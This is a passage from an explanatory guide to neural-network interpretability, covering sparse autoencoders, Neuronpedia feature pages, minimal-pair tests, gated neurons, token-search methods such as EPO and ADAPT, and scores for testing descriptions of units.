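- law: (−0.6, 0.8)
- sport: (−0.6, −0.8)

A word about law with a strength of 5 gives the activations (−3, 4), and a word about sport with the same strength gives (−3, −4). The first number is −3 both times, so showing it alone can't distinguish law from sport, but showing both numbers can.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

In a real model, nobody knows the directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a set of directions from recorded activations. It has two parts:

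z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder turns the layer's activations x into a longer list z, with one number for each learned feature. ReLU sets the negative ones to 0. The decoder multiplies each feature's activation by that feature's direction and adds the results to get x̂, a reconstruction of x. The W terms are weights and the b terms are constants, all of which training adjusts to reduce

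loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (the sum of the numbers in z)

The reconstruction loss, ‖x − x̂‖², is the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt activations. The sparsity loss penalises active features, and λ sets the balance between the two losses.

In the two-number example, let each feature's encoder weights equal its direction, with all constants at 0. For the word about law, x is (−3, 4). The encoder gives −3 for music, 1.8 + 3.2 = 5 for law and 1.8 − 3.2 = −1.4 for sport, and the two negative values become 0. The decoder returns 5 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (−3, 4). The reconstruction is perfect, so with λ at 0.1 the total loss is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5.

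Without the sparsity loss, training would not favour these directions. A feature for (−1, 0) with an activation of 3 and a feature for (0, 1) with an activation of 4 also rebuild (−3, 4) perfectly, but their activations add up to 7 instead of 5, so the sparsity loss is higher.

The method works less well when several features are active together. A word about both law and sport, each with a strength of 5, gives (−6, 0). The encoder returns 3.6 for each feature, and the decoder rebuilds (−4.32, 0), a squared error of 2.8. The sparsity loss also pulls activations below their true values. With λ at 1, an activation of 4.5 for the single law word gives a total loss of 4.75, compared with 5 for the correct activation of 5. Some newer designs avoid this by dropping the sparsity loss. TopK, for example, keeps a fixed number of the highest activations and sets the rest to 0.

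In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders of a typical size on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Each autoencoder rewrites the 2,304 numbers for a token as 73,728 features, of which between 80 and 320 are active on average. Training used 500 million tokens of text and took about 12 hours on one graphics processor.

The features have no labels after training. A common way to label one is to collect the texts that activate it and ask a language model what they have in common (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025).

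### What the autoencoder leaves out

The reconstruction is never exact. Korznikov and colleagues measure its quality by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that always returns the average. Their trained autoencoders reached about 0.85, so the features a user can look up leave out roughly 15 per cent of the variation in the layer's activations. Researchers who use an autoencoder to trace a model's calculations have to include this remainder as an error term, which has no label but may still affect the output.

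Features can also divide the model's concepts awkwardly. In splitting, one feature in a small autoencoder becomes several narrower features in a larger one. In absorption, a feature that looks general fails to fire on some inputs it should cover. For example, one feature might fire on words that begin with "gu" and another on "guitar". If the guitar feature's direction already includes the component for "begins with gu", the general feature can stay at 0 on "guitar", which lowers the sparsity loss. A user would see "guitar" as an unexplained exception to the "gu" feature.

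*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) suggests that splitting may partly reflect the model itself. It builds features from groups of neurons and finds that the model adds groups together to represent more specific concepts, so the same neurons contribute to several features. These features scored about as well as those of sparse autoencoders on interpretability tests.

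### Whether learned features are worth the trouble

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026, first released in 2024) provides the best-known evidence in favour of learned features over neurons. It compares 100 random features from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet with 100 random neurons and finds the features significantly more interpretable on average. The features' activations were also more specific to what they seemed to detect, whereas the neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts.

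*Darkness Visible* (2026) suggests that few neurons may be readable without sparse autoencoders. It identifies 27 neurons that make sense individually and classes about 3,040 others as entangled, so less than 1 per cent are readable. According to the paper, sparse autoencoders should be most valuable for the entangled neurons.

To test whether autoencoders find the right directions, Korznikov and colleagues made artificial data whose true directions were known. Each sample was the sum of about 20 directions from a set of 3,200 random ones in a 100-dimensional space. When some directions occurred much more often than others, as is realistic, three of the four autoencoder designs reached an explained variance of 0.71 but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, almost all of them among the most frequent. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43 per cent.

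When all 3,200 directions were equally common, the TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9 per cent of them from 100 numbers, while another design, BatchTopK, recovered only three. The 100 numbers therefore held enough information to recover almost all the directions, but a good reconstruction did not show whether an autoencoder had found them.

The true features of a real model are unknown, so the team compared trained autoencoders with three versions whose training froze or restricted an essential part. The first kept the decoder directions at their random starting values, the second kept the encoder weights at theirs, and the third let the decoder directions move only a limited distance from a random start.

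| Measure | Restricted versions | Full training |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Matching single features to known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's output through features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These scores are uncomfortably close, though the restricted versions are not completely random. The limited-movement version can turn each direction until its cosine similarity with the starting direction falls to 0.8. At that limit, it can have a similarity of 0.6 with a direction orthogonal to the starting one, which leaves considerable room for learning. In the other versions, the remaining weights still adapt to the model.

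Restricted features are as sparse as ordinary ones and score almost as highly, so part of the features' advantage over neurons may come from firing rarely rather than from matching the model's own directions. A high interpretability score is therefore a reason to inspect a feature, but weak evidence that the model uses it. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026), an April update from the Neuronpedia website, announces a standard test set with 16,000 artificial features, on which developers can check new designs against a known answer.

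Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, question whether neurons need to be replaced with learned features. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sentence openings such as "The parents" and measured its preference for "are" over "is". They then looked for the smallest set of units that preserved this preference when all the others were fixed at their average activations. About 200 neurons reproduced nearly all of it, which was about as few units as learned features required.

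The team believed earlier comparisons had been unfair to neurons because researchers recorded the output of the MLP, the part of each layer that contains the neurons, after a weight matrix had mixed the neurons together. Recording the neurons before this step made the set needed to control a behaviour about 100 times smaller. However, the experiment does not measure whether each neuron has a single meaning, so even a small set could consist of polysemantic neurons that are hard to interpret.

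Learned features also have mixed results in practical use. Arora and colleagues note that methods trained on labelled examples often outperform them, while *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) defends their use for changing a model's output if users select the right features. They remain the most convenient starting point for inspection, mainly because people have already computed and published so many.

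### Looking up one feature

Neuronpedia, which Johnny Lin created, holds more than 50 million features and other directions. It covers models from GPT-2 Small to recent ones such as Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek V4 Flash. A user can search the written labels or enter a text and see which features respond to it. Entering a text is usually safer because it doesn't depend on the labels being right.

One example is feature 115968, which *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) discusses and Neuronpedia labels "Gu followed by letters or syllables". A feature's page has four kinds of evidence, which help answer different questions.

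The page lists the passages that activate the feature most strongly, with each token shaded by the feature's activation. This feature fires at the start of "guarana", "gucci" and "guillaume". A drink ingredient, a fashion house and a French name have little in common except their spelling, so the label seems reasonable. Checking which token is brightest is useful because a feature that seems to be about a whole passage may respond to one word in it.

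**Activation density** is the share of tokens on which the feature fires, shown with a histogram of how strongly it fires. The density indicates how much of the feature's behaviour the top passages cover. If a feature fires on 0.001 per cent of tokens, a million tokens contain about ten firings, and the user can read them all. At 2 per cent there are 20,000, so the top 20 passages cover one firing in a thousand. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) excluded features with densities below 0.001 per cent or above 2 per cent from its benchmark examples, because features that are almost never or almost always active are difficult to interpret.

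**Promoted output tokens.** The page also lists the tokens that the feature makes more or less likely to come next. The usual calculation multiplies the feature's decoder direction by the vector that the model uses to score each token. If "court" has the vector (−1, 2) and "goal" has (−1, −2), the law direction from the earlier example gives 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2 for "court" and 0.6 − 1.6 = −1 for "goal". The "gu" feature might promote endings that complete such words. The calculation ignores what later layers do with the feature, so the list is more informative for features near the end of a model than for those near the beginning.

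**Live testing.** The user types any text, and the site runs the model and displays the feature's activation on every token. The other three panels summarise text that somebody else chose, but here users can try their own examples and may find that the feature's label is wrong.

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a similar dashboard for models that sort texts into classes, such as news topics. It shows examples, has a box for the user's own text, and plots a feature's activation against the probability of each class. It also shows which classes the model confuses when the feature is active. If a feature fires on sports statistics, the probability of the sports class would probably rise with its activation, but this would not show that the feature causes the classification, since other features probably fire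 on the same articles.

### Testing a feature with minimal pairs

Top-activating passages differ from other text in many ways, so they don't show which difference affects the activation. To test one difference, the user can compare activations on a minimal pair, which is two sentences that differ only in that respect.

The pairs below would test the "gu" label. The predictions follow from the label and are not results.

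| Pair | What the pair changes | Prediction if the label is right |
|---|---|---|
| She bought a Gucci bag. / She bought a Prada bag. | The spelling, but hardly the topic | Fires only on "Gucci" |
| He plays the guitar. / He plays the violin. | The spelling, with a word not in the known examples | Fires only on "guitar" |
| They saw a guard. / They saw a jaguar. | Whether "gu" begins the word | Fires only on "guard" |
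| They fed the gulls. / They fed the goose. | The spelling, with a similar opening sound in some accents | Fires only on "gulls" |

Writing down the predictions beforehand prevents the user from adjusting the label to fit the results. If a prediction fails, for example because the feature stays at 0 on "guitar", the label may be wrong, or another feature may have absorbed that word. Entering the same sentence in the site's search shows which features respond to it.

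Language models read from left to right, so a feature's activation on a token can't depend on anything after it, and the two texts in a pair have to differ at or before the token being compared. The model also receives tokens instead of letters, and "jaguar" may reach it in pieces that don't include "gu". The encoder turns every negative value into 0, so an activation of 0 can come from a value just below 0. A drop from 0.3 to 0 may therefore mean very little, while a drop from 8 to 0 is clear.

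Some labels fail such tests badly. *SAEExplainer* (2026) discusses feature 31936, which a baseline method labelled "third-person singular verbs". Texts written to match this label did not activate the feature, which responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. Three test sentences could have revealed this: one about an invented film called *Everybody Hates Tuesday*, one that changes the verb in the title to make *Everybody Loves Tuesday*, and one that keeps the verb but drops the title, about a man who hates Tuesdays.

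Labels are often too broad in this way. Another feature in the same paper had a Neuronpedia label about web development instructions, but texts written to match it produced zero activation, because the feature responds to code in one programming language, Dart. *SAEVerbalizer* also describes a feature labelled as being about lasting and eternal states, but its highest activation is always on the word "forever". Replacing "forever" with "eternally" would quickly test whether the feature responds to the meaning or just the word.

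### Neurons with two input signals

A learned feature's activation is usually zero or positive, so one list of top examples covers its strongest responses. Neurons in recent language models are more complicated. Many models, including the Llama and Gemma families, use gated neurons, which calculate two signals from the same input and multiply them. In the SwiGLU version,

activation = Swish(gate) × in

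where Swish(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g)). For large positive values, Swish returns almost the same number. For negative values, it returns a small negative number that never falls below about −0.28. Each signal can be positive or negative, so there are four cases:

| Gate | In | Swish(gate) | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.76 | 5.28 |
| 2 | −3 | 1.76 | −5.28 |
| −2 | 3 | −0.24 | −0.72 |
| −2 | −3 | −0.24 | 0.72 |

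The neuron can therefore produce a positive activation when the gate and in signals are both positive or both negative. A list of the highest activations will contain almost only cases where both are positive, because a negative gate makes the result small. Sampling the whole range of activations still doesn't separate the two cases if the viewer records only the product. An activation of 0.72, for example, can come from a gate of −2 and an in signal of −3, or from a gate of 2 and an in signal of 0.41.

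Gerstner and Schütze (2026) present *GLUScope*, a viewer that records both signals and shows separate examples for each of the four cases, along with how often each case occurs. They ran the language model OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens, which took five days on one graphics processor, and kept the 16 strongest examples of each kind.

One neuron in the model's last layer shows why the separation matters. Its output weights correspond closely to the word "again", so a positive activation makes "again" more likely as the next word. The weights for both input signals correspond to the opposite of "again". In 67.7 per cent of cases, the gate was positive and the in signal was negative, which gives a negative activation. Gerstner and Schütze had expected the two signals to have the same sign most of the time, because their weights are so similar.

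When both signals were positive, the examples had no obvious pattern. The two strongest were on "door" and on the end of "volcanoes". When both were negative, which happened 17 per cent of the time, the strongest examples were mostly places where "again" was the correct or a plausible next word, such as after "once". Because of the neuron's weights, both input signals are negative when the model already favours "again", so their product is positive and the neuron strengthens "again" further.

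These activations reach only 1.58, compared with 3.48 when both signals are positive and −5.12 when only the in signal is negative. A viewer that displayed only the highest and lowest activations would have missed the neuron's clearest pattern. In the most common case, the next word was usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead". Gerstner and Schütze don't see an obvious link to "again", but a negative activation makes that word less likely, which might help when another adverb fits better.

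This example covers only one neuron, and the patterns were judged by eye, so it doesn't show how often the four cases have different meanings. The public website covers only a few selected neurons, though users can generate more pages in under a minute each. The tool also can't directly handle mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their neurons.

Negative activations can also carry meaning in neurons without a gate. Lin and colleagues describe a Neuronpedia page, for a small OpenAI model of Python code, that shows the strongest positive and negative examples side by side. One neuron's positive examples are the keyword "for", and its negative examples are the function "sorted".

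### Why gradient ascent doesn't work directly on text

Synthesising a preferred input is harder for text than for images because tokens are discrete, so they can't be adjusted gradually as pixel values can. A language model looks up each token in a table to get a list of numbers. Only the lists in the table correspond to tokens, so changing one slightly generally produces a list that matches no token.

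Suppose each token had just one number, with "cat" at 0, "dog" at 1 and "car" at 4, and a unit's activation had a positive slope at "cat". A step of 0.4 gives a value that matches no token, and the nearest token is still "cat". A step large enough to reach "car" goes well beyond the range where the slope reliably predicts the activation. In real models, researchers who optimised these numbers freely and then rounded to the nearest tokens often lost most of the activation.

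Token-search methods use the gradient only to suggest replacements, then test each suggestion by running the model. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which its developers designed for finding prompts that defeat a model's safety training, estimates the effect of replacing a token as

change ≈ gradient · (new token's numbers − old token's numbers)

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If the gradient is (2, −1) and the old token is (0, 1), a new token at (3, 2) has an estimated effect of 6 − 1 = 5, and one at (0, 3) has an estimated effect of −2. One backward pass gives this estimate for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the prompt.

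The result is usually gibberish, for much the same reason that unregularised images are noise. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, add a penalty on improbable text:

L(t) = a(t) − λ C(t)

Here a(t) is the unit's activation for the prompt t, and C(t) is the prompt's cross-entropy. This is the average of −ln p over the prompt's tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each token based on the words before it. Ordinary text in 12-token pieces averages 3.7, or a typical probability of about 1 in 40 per token. The team treats prompts with a cross-entropy below 6 as reasonably normal.

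The right λ differs between units, so their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), uses eight values from 0.1 to 10 at once:

1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens.
2. For each prompt, use the gradient to list the 512 most promising tokens at each position.
3. Make 32 copies of each prompt and replace one token in each copy with a token from these lists.
4. Run the model on all 256 copies and keep the best one for each value of λ.
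5. Repeat this 300 times. Every 30 rounds, discard all but one prompt and build up the set again, to escape from dead ends.

A run takes about 200 seconds and produces a range of prompts, from natural text with a modest activation to gibberish with a high one. For one neuron in the language model Pythia-12B, a prompt ending in "ie example, if" had a cross-entropy of 3.81 and an activation of 6.71, while a much stranger prompt had values of 8.16 and 10.16. The strange prompt scores higher when λ is 0.5 (6.1 against 4.8), but the natural one scores higher when λ is 1 (2.9 against 2.0).

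### What the search found

That neuron responds to "for example", "i.e.", "eg" and the Spanish "ejemplo", and to misspellings such as "exmaple". Combinations like "ie for example" activate it more than either phrase alone, so it may be adding up evidence from several detectors. Thompson and colleagues doubt that a dataset search would have found some of these prompts. At a normal cross-entropy of about 4, synthetic prompts reached activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the best examples from 500 million tokens of text.

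The neuron is still polysemantic. Activations above 5 come almost exclusively from phrases about examples, but many other prompts produce lower activations, which someone who looked only at the synthetic prompts would miss. Another neuron, in the third layer, responded to list numbers, words such as "modules", and the word "depending" even at its highest activations, and the search did little to explain it.

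The search is also unreliable. In 60 runs on the "example" neuron, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, so a single run could have missed the pattern. When the team searched for text that matched random directions in the residual stream, a scan of 100 million tokens did slightly better than EPO among prompts with a cross-entropy below 6. EPO's advantage in that test came from unnatural text.

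Thompson and colleagues test which parts of a synthetic prompt matter by replacing each token in turn with 32 alternatives and recording how far the activation falls. This automatically produces a large set of minimal pairs. If every replacement for one token removes the activation, that exact token is probably essential.

### Later search methods

Graham and colleagues extended EPO and applied it to 205 learned features. One extension periodically uses GPT-4o to suggest variations on the best prompts. The other freezes the tokens with the highest activations and uses a second model to rewrite the words between them. Standard EPO beat the top dataset example on 95 per cent of features, and the rewriting version beat standard EPO on 60 per cent.

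GPT-4o on its own, given the feature's Neuronpedia label and top examples, beat the top dataset example on only 17 per cent of features. Sometimes the label misled it, as with a feature that mostly fires on the number "1". For another feature, the top examples suggested recent celebrities, but the search got stronger activations from famous people of the past.

These comparisons count prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. The upper limit is high, corresponding to a typical probability of about 1 in 8,000 per token, so many of the winning prompts may read strangely.

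In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) doubt that fluency helps at all. Their method first grows several prompts from single tokens by adding likely next words and keeping the versions with the highest activation. It then alternates between replacements chosen using the gradient and replacements that are likely under the language model. Groups of prompts develop independently so that one early success doesn't dominate the search. On 486 features of Gemma 2 2B, ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70 per cent and higher than EPO on 79 per cent.

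In the same test, GCG beat EPO on 63 per cent of features, whereas Graham and colleagues found EPO ahead on 92 per cent. Different scoring rules probably explain most of this gap. Cardoso and colleagues compare activations whether or not the text is readable, while the earlier benchmark excludes most of GCG's output as too improbable. GCG also had six independent attempts in the newer test.

Three raters then scored prompts for 60 features from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (obvious and matching the known examples). Adding a fluency penalty to GCG made no significant difference to the scores, and strong penalties lowered the activations. Prompts that activated their features more strongly were generally easier to interpret, even when they were gibberish, and ADAPT's prompts scored best.

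However, the raters saw each feature's description and top dataset examples next to the prompts, so they only had to recognise a known pattern, which is easier than working out an unknown one from gibberish. A clear pattern that differs from the dataset examples also scores only 4 points on the scale, although discovering such patterns is a main reason for synthesising text. A fairer test would be to show raters only the prompts, have them describe the pattern, and check their descriptions on new text.

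Token search takes about 80 seconds per feature, so searching for all 16,384 features in one of the autoencoders that Cardoso and colleagues used would take about 15 days on one graphics processor. As with images, it is better to start with a dataset search and keep synthesis for the puzzling features. Token search is also useful for combinations of features that rarely occur together in ordinary text. When Cardoso and colleagues searched for text that activated both a feature for Marvel films and a feature for magnets, one result contained "Stark magnet", after the Marvel character Tony Stark.

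## Testing a description of a unit on new inputs

Top-activating examples, minimal pairs and synthetic inputs all help a user write a description of a unit, such as "animal and human faces" for the toolbox's channel 151. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) treats such a description as a hypothesis about what the unit does, so it has to imply predictions that could turn out wrong.

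### From a description to predictions

The order of the steps matters:

1. Write down the description, and choose the activation above which the unit counts as firing.
2. Collect inputs that nobody used to write the description. Some should fit it in unusual ways, some should be near misses that look as if they fit, and the rest should be ordinary.
3. For each input, record whether the description predicts firing, without looking at the activation.
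4. Run the network and compare the predictions with the activations.

The table shows invented results for the face description, with a firing threshold of 10.

| Picture | Prediction | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Woman's face | Fires | 60 |
| Dog's face | Fires | 45 |
| Cat's face | Fires | 40 |
| Lion's face | Fires | 35 |
| Parrot's face | Fires | 4 |
| Fish's face | Fires | 2 |
| Plate with two olives | Silent | 14 |
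| Back of a head | Silent | 3 |
| Clock | Silent | 2 |
| Tree | Silent | 1 |
| Chair | Silent | 0 |
| Road | Silent | 0 |

The unit fires on five pictures, and the description predicted four of them, so recall is 80 per cent. The description predicted six firings, and four happened, so precision is 67 per cent. Precision and recall are swapped relative to the earlier example with 10,000 images, because that example judged the unit as a detector of faces, while this test judges the description as a predictor of the unit. The correlation between predictions (1 or 0) and activations is 0.67, and calculating it requires no threshold.

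The errors suggest a better description, perhaps "mammal faces, and sometimes two dark spots on a pale background". This is a new hypothesis, so it needs to be tested on new pictures. Without the parrot, the fish and the three near misses, precision and recall would both have been 100 per cent, and there would have been no apparent reason to revise the description. Twelve pictures are also far too few, since four correct predictions out of six are compatible with a true precision from about 22 to 96 per cent.

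*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) has a usable test for text, with eight texts that fit the concept, eight hard negatives and four neutral texts. It applied this test to each reference feature that did not come from public presets. Which texts count as hard negatives depends on the claim. The 2026 survey notes that a feature for a grammatical contrast should still activate when the words change, while a feature for one particular word need not.

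Paraphrases are a good source of inputs that fit a description in unusual wording. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) warns that a feature can look coherent on its top examples and still fail to activate when the same content is worded differently. A TopK autoencoder allows only a fixed number of features to be active, so this can happen even when the evidence for the feature is still there, because other features score higher. The description may then give the feature's meaning correctly but fail to predict when it activates.

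### Choosing a score

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses six pictures to show how much the choice of score matters. They show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the unit fires on the dogs and the cat. The last column gives the intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pictures that both fit the description and activate the unit, divided by the number that do either or both.

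| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| Cat | 33% | 100% | 33% |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Animal | 100% | 50% | 50% |

If a unit detects pets, the description "animal" scores as well as "pet" on recall, and "cat" scores as well as "pet" on precision. One of the most common checks is to show people a unit's top-activating images and ask whether the description fits them. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this measures only recall, so a description that is much too broad can get a perfect score.

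The team used this observation to design two tests of the scores. In the first, they randomly deleted half of the correct labels for a unit, to imitate a description that is too narrow. In the second, they added wrong labels until there were twice as many in total, to imitate a description that is too broad. A sound score should fall in both tests. Of 18 scores, only correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1-score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve passed.

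Most of the failures come from units that rarely fire. If a unit fires on one input in 1,000, a description that never predicts firing is 99.9 per cent accurate. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the scores on units whose correct description is known, such as class outputs, and measured how reliably each score ranked correct descriptions above wrong ones. Correlation did best, with 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and recall reached 0.67.

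### What people can predict from pictures

A person can also make the predictions from pictures, without a written description. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, used this method to measure how much synthetic images help. Each participant saw reference images for one channel of GoogLeNet, some that activated it strongly and some that activated it very little. Alongside these were two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's activation range. The participant chose the one they expected to activate the channel more, so random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

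In the first experiment, 10 participants answered correctly 82 per cent of the time with synthetic reference images, made by the method of *Feature Visualization*, and 92 per cent of the time with photographs. They also gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs, and with more confidence. The team had included the photographs only as a baseline and was surprised by the result.

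A second experiment, with 23 participants, varied the reference images. With a single strongly activating image, accuracy was 73 per cent for photographs and about 64 per cent for synthetic images. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, it was 91 per cent for photographs and 72 per cent for synthetic images. It therefore seems worthwhile for a viewer to show weakly activating images too. Participants who knew convolutional networks did no better than the others.

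One explanation is that the reference photographs resembled those in the question. Both came from the extreme end of the channel's range, so a participant who saw nine beaches could pick the beach without knowing whether the channel responds to sand, sea or sky. Borowski and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that users mostly want to know how units behave on natural inputs. That is fair, but the experiment still measures recognition of similar pictures as much as knowledge of what activates the channel.

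Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, removed this advantage by using two copies of the same strongly activating photograph, so general resemblance no longer helped. Each copy had a square over a different part, filled with the average colour of the pixels beneath it. One square lowered the channel's activation as much as possible, and the other as little as possible. Participants chose the copy with the higher activation. The team recruited 323 crowd workers, and the paper's two first authors also took the test.

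| Reference images | Choosing between two photographs (2020) | Choosing between two covered copies (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 82% | 67–68% |
| Photographs | 92% | 66–67% |
| None | Close to 50% | 60% |

Photographs no longer had an advantage, which supports the resemblance explanation, though the tasks also differ in other ways. Synthetic images, which are supposed to isolate the cause of an activation, were no better than photographs. Mixing the two, or blurring all but the most important patch of each photograph, made no real difference. A participant with no reference images could score 63 per cent by always choosing the copy in which the main object is uncovered, so each display added only a few points. The two authors scored just 1 to 6 points more than the crowd workers, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the low scores.

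The 2021 team suggests that photographs also work well because people are used to looking at them and so draw more consistent information from them. Participants who saw photographs did agree with each other more often than those who saw synthetic images.

### Larger models and weaker activations

Larger networks might be easier to interpret, because they have more units and could give each feature its own. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this by repeating the choice between two photographs for 767 units in nine models. The smallest model, GoogLeNet, had 6.8 million weights, and the largest had 89 million. Some had trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 crowd workers gave over 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed quality checks.

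With photographs as references, accuracy was around 80 per cent for every model. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, then almost a decade old, and the newest designs did slightly worse. Synthetic images helped less than photographs in every model tested with them. The experiment tested only single units, so larger models may still have interpretable directions that don't align with single units.

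The 80 per cent accuracy also depends on an easy question, since the two photographs came from the extreme ends of the unit's activation range. For two of the models, the team kept the same reference images but took the new photographs from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very top. Accuracy dropped sharply when the reference images were photographs, and fell close to chance when they were synthetic. It fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. The units' activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster at the top, so the team sees no sign that the units behaved differently on the harder photographs. Learning to recognise the images that activate a unit most strongly therefore gave participants little help with images that activate it slightly less.

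A description can fit all of a unit's top images and still miss most of the inputs that activate it. Suppose a unit has an activation of 8 on 100 snow scenes, 3 on 900 pictures of dogs and 0 on 9,000 other images, and the description is "snow". All of the top 100 images fit. But if any positive activation counts as firing, the unit fires on 1,000 images and the description covers only 100 of them, a recall of 10 per cent. A threshold of 5 would raise recall to 100 per cent by excluding the dog pictures, which would hide the unit's response to them.

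Correlation also hides flaws in a description when the test uses top-and-random sampling, where half of the inputs are top-activating examples and half are random. With 25 top-activating snow scenes and 25 random images, two of them dogs, the correlation is 0.99, compared with 0.67 over all 10,000 images. In tests by Oikarinen and colleagues, correlation often failed to penalise overly broad descriptions under this sampling, and its score for ranking known descriptions fell from 0.88 to 0.66. Reporting precision and recall separately for strong, medium and weak activations would avoid the problem.

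### Overlap with labelled image regions

*Network Dissection* (2017) tests convolutional channels against a fixed list of concepts, with no person or language model in the loop. It uses Broden, a collection of images in which people have marked the pixels that belong to each colour, texture, material, part, object or scene. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) sets out the procedure. The software runs every image through the network and finds the level that only the top 0.5 per cent of a channel's activations exceed. It enlarges each activation map to the size of the image and marks the pixels above that level. Then it compares the marked pixels with the labelled region for every concept:

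IoU = (pixels that are both marked and labelled) / (pixels that are marked, labelled or both)

If a channel marks 300 pixels, dogs cover 400, and 100 pixels are in both, the intersection over union (IoU) for the label "dog" is 100 / 600, or 0.17. The channel gets the label with the highest IoU, and it counts as a detector if that IoU is above 0.04.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that the IoU threshold of 0.04 is surprisingly low and is given without justification. When the marked and labelled regions are the same size, they need to share only about 8 per cent of their pixels to reach it. Even the best units in the 2017 paper's illustrations have an IoU of at most 0.30, and only a small fraction of units in the best-scoring network reach the threshold.

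The method partly explains the low values. A channel marks about 0.5 per cent of all pixels, so if a concept covers 10 per cent of them, the IoU cannot exceed 0.05, even if the channel fires only on that concept. A low value may therefore reflect how much of the images the concept covers. *Network Dissection* reports that its qualitative results did not depend on the threshold. The score seems more useful for comparing networks than for deciding whether one channel is a dog detector.

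The result also depends on the list of concepts. As *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) acknowledges, a unit that matches an understandable concept will score badly if Broden has no label for it. If the list had no entry for spirals, a spiral detector might receive the label "staircase" with a low IoU, and a user would wrongly conclude that the unit has no clear meaning. As *CoSy* notes, the method also considers only one concept at a time, so a channel that responds to dog faces and printed flowers gets at most one correct label. The method marks only the top 0.5 per cent of activations, so the score does not measure weaker responses.

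### Descriptions from language models

Testing by hand is slow and expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that running their experiment on all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 initial participants named the concept behind learned features of a vision model and then predicted the activations on ten images. They took 25 minutes on average to do this for two features.

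In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 read text that activated a neuron and write a short description of the neuron. In a separate step called simulation, GPT-4 received only the description and predicted the neuron's activation on every token of a test text. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

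The team did this for all 307,200 neurons of the 2019 model GPT-2 XL. According to OpenAI's announcement, just over 1,000 descriptions, about 0.3 per cent, scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. Human descriptions were better than GPT-4's. Many neurons may also have no short description, because they respond to several things or detect something people have no word for.

Even the high scores overstated how well the descriptions fit, because the test texts came from top-and-random sampling. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied a stricter standard, under which a neuron should activate on all texts that fit its description and on no others. Even the descriptions to which GPT-4 assigned the highest confidence had high error rates.

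EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose a collection of text contains "stop" 1,000 times, 40 of them after "don't" and 10 after "won't". The description "the word *stop*" has a recall of 100 per cent and a precision of 5 per cent. "*Stop* after *don't*" has a recall of 80 per cent and a precision of 100 per cent. A few random passages will probably not contain "stop", so a top-and-random test would not show that the first description is far too broad.

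Newer pipelines mostly have the scoring model answer yes-or-no questions, which takes less compute than predicting an activation for every token. In detection, the model is given the description and a passage, and answers whether anything in the passage fits the description. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the model answers whether those tokens fit. The usual score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of activating passages the model accepts and the share of other passages it rejects, so random guessing gives 0.5.

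Many pipelines now also choose passages from across the activation range. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) tests descriptions on 50 activating examples spread evenly over ten activation levels. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) found that descriptions score significantly better when the model that writes them sees examples from across the range instead of only the strongest ones.

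The scoring model can also make mistakes. *C²R* (2026) compared GPT-5-mini's judgements with people's and reports that they matched 97.3 per cent of the time, with a correlation of 0.74. A match rate can be high just because most answers are "no", so the correlation is probably the better guide.

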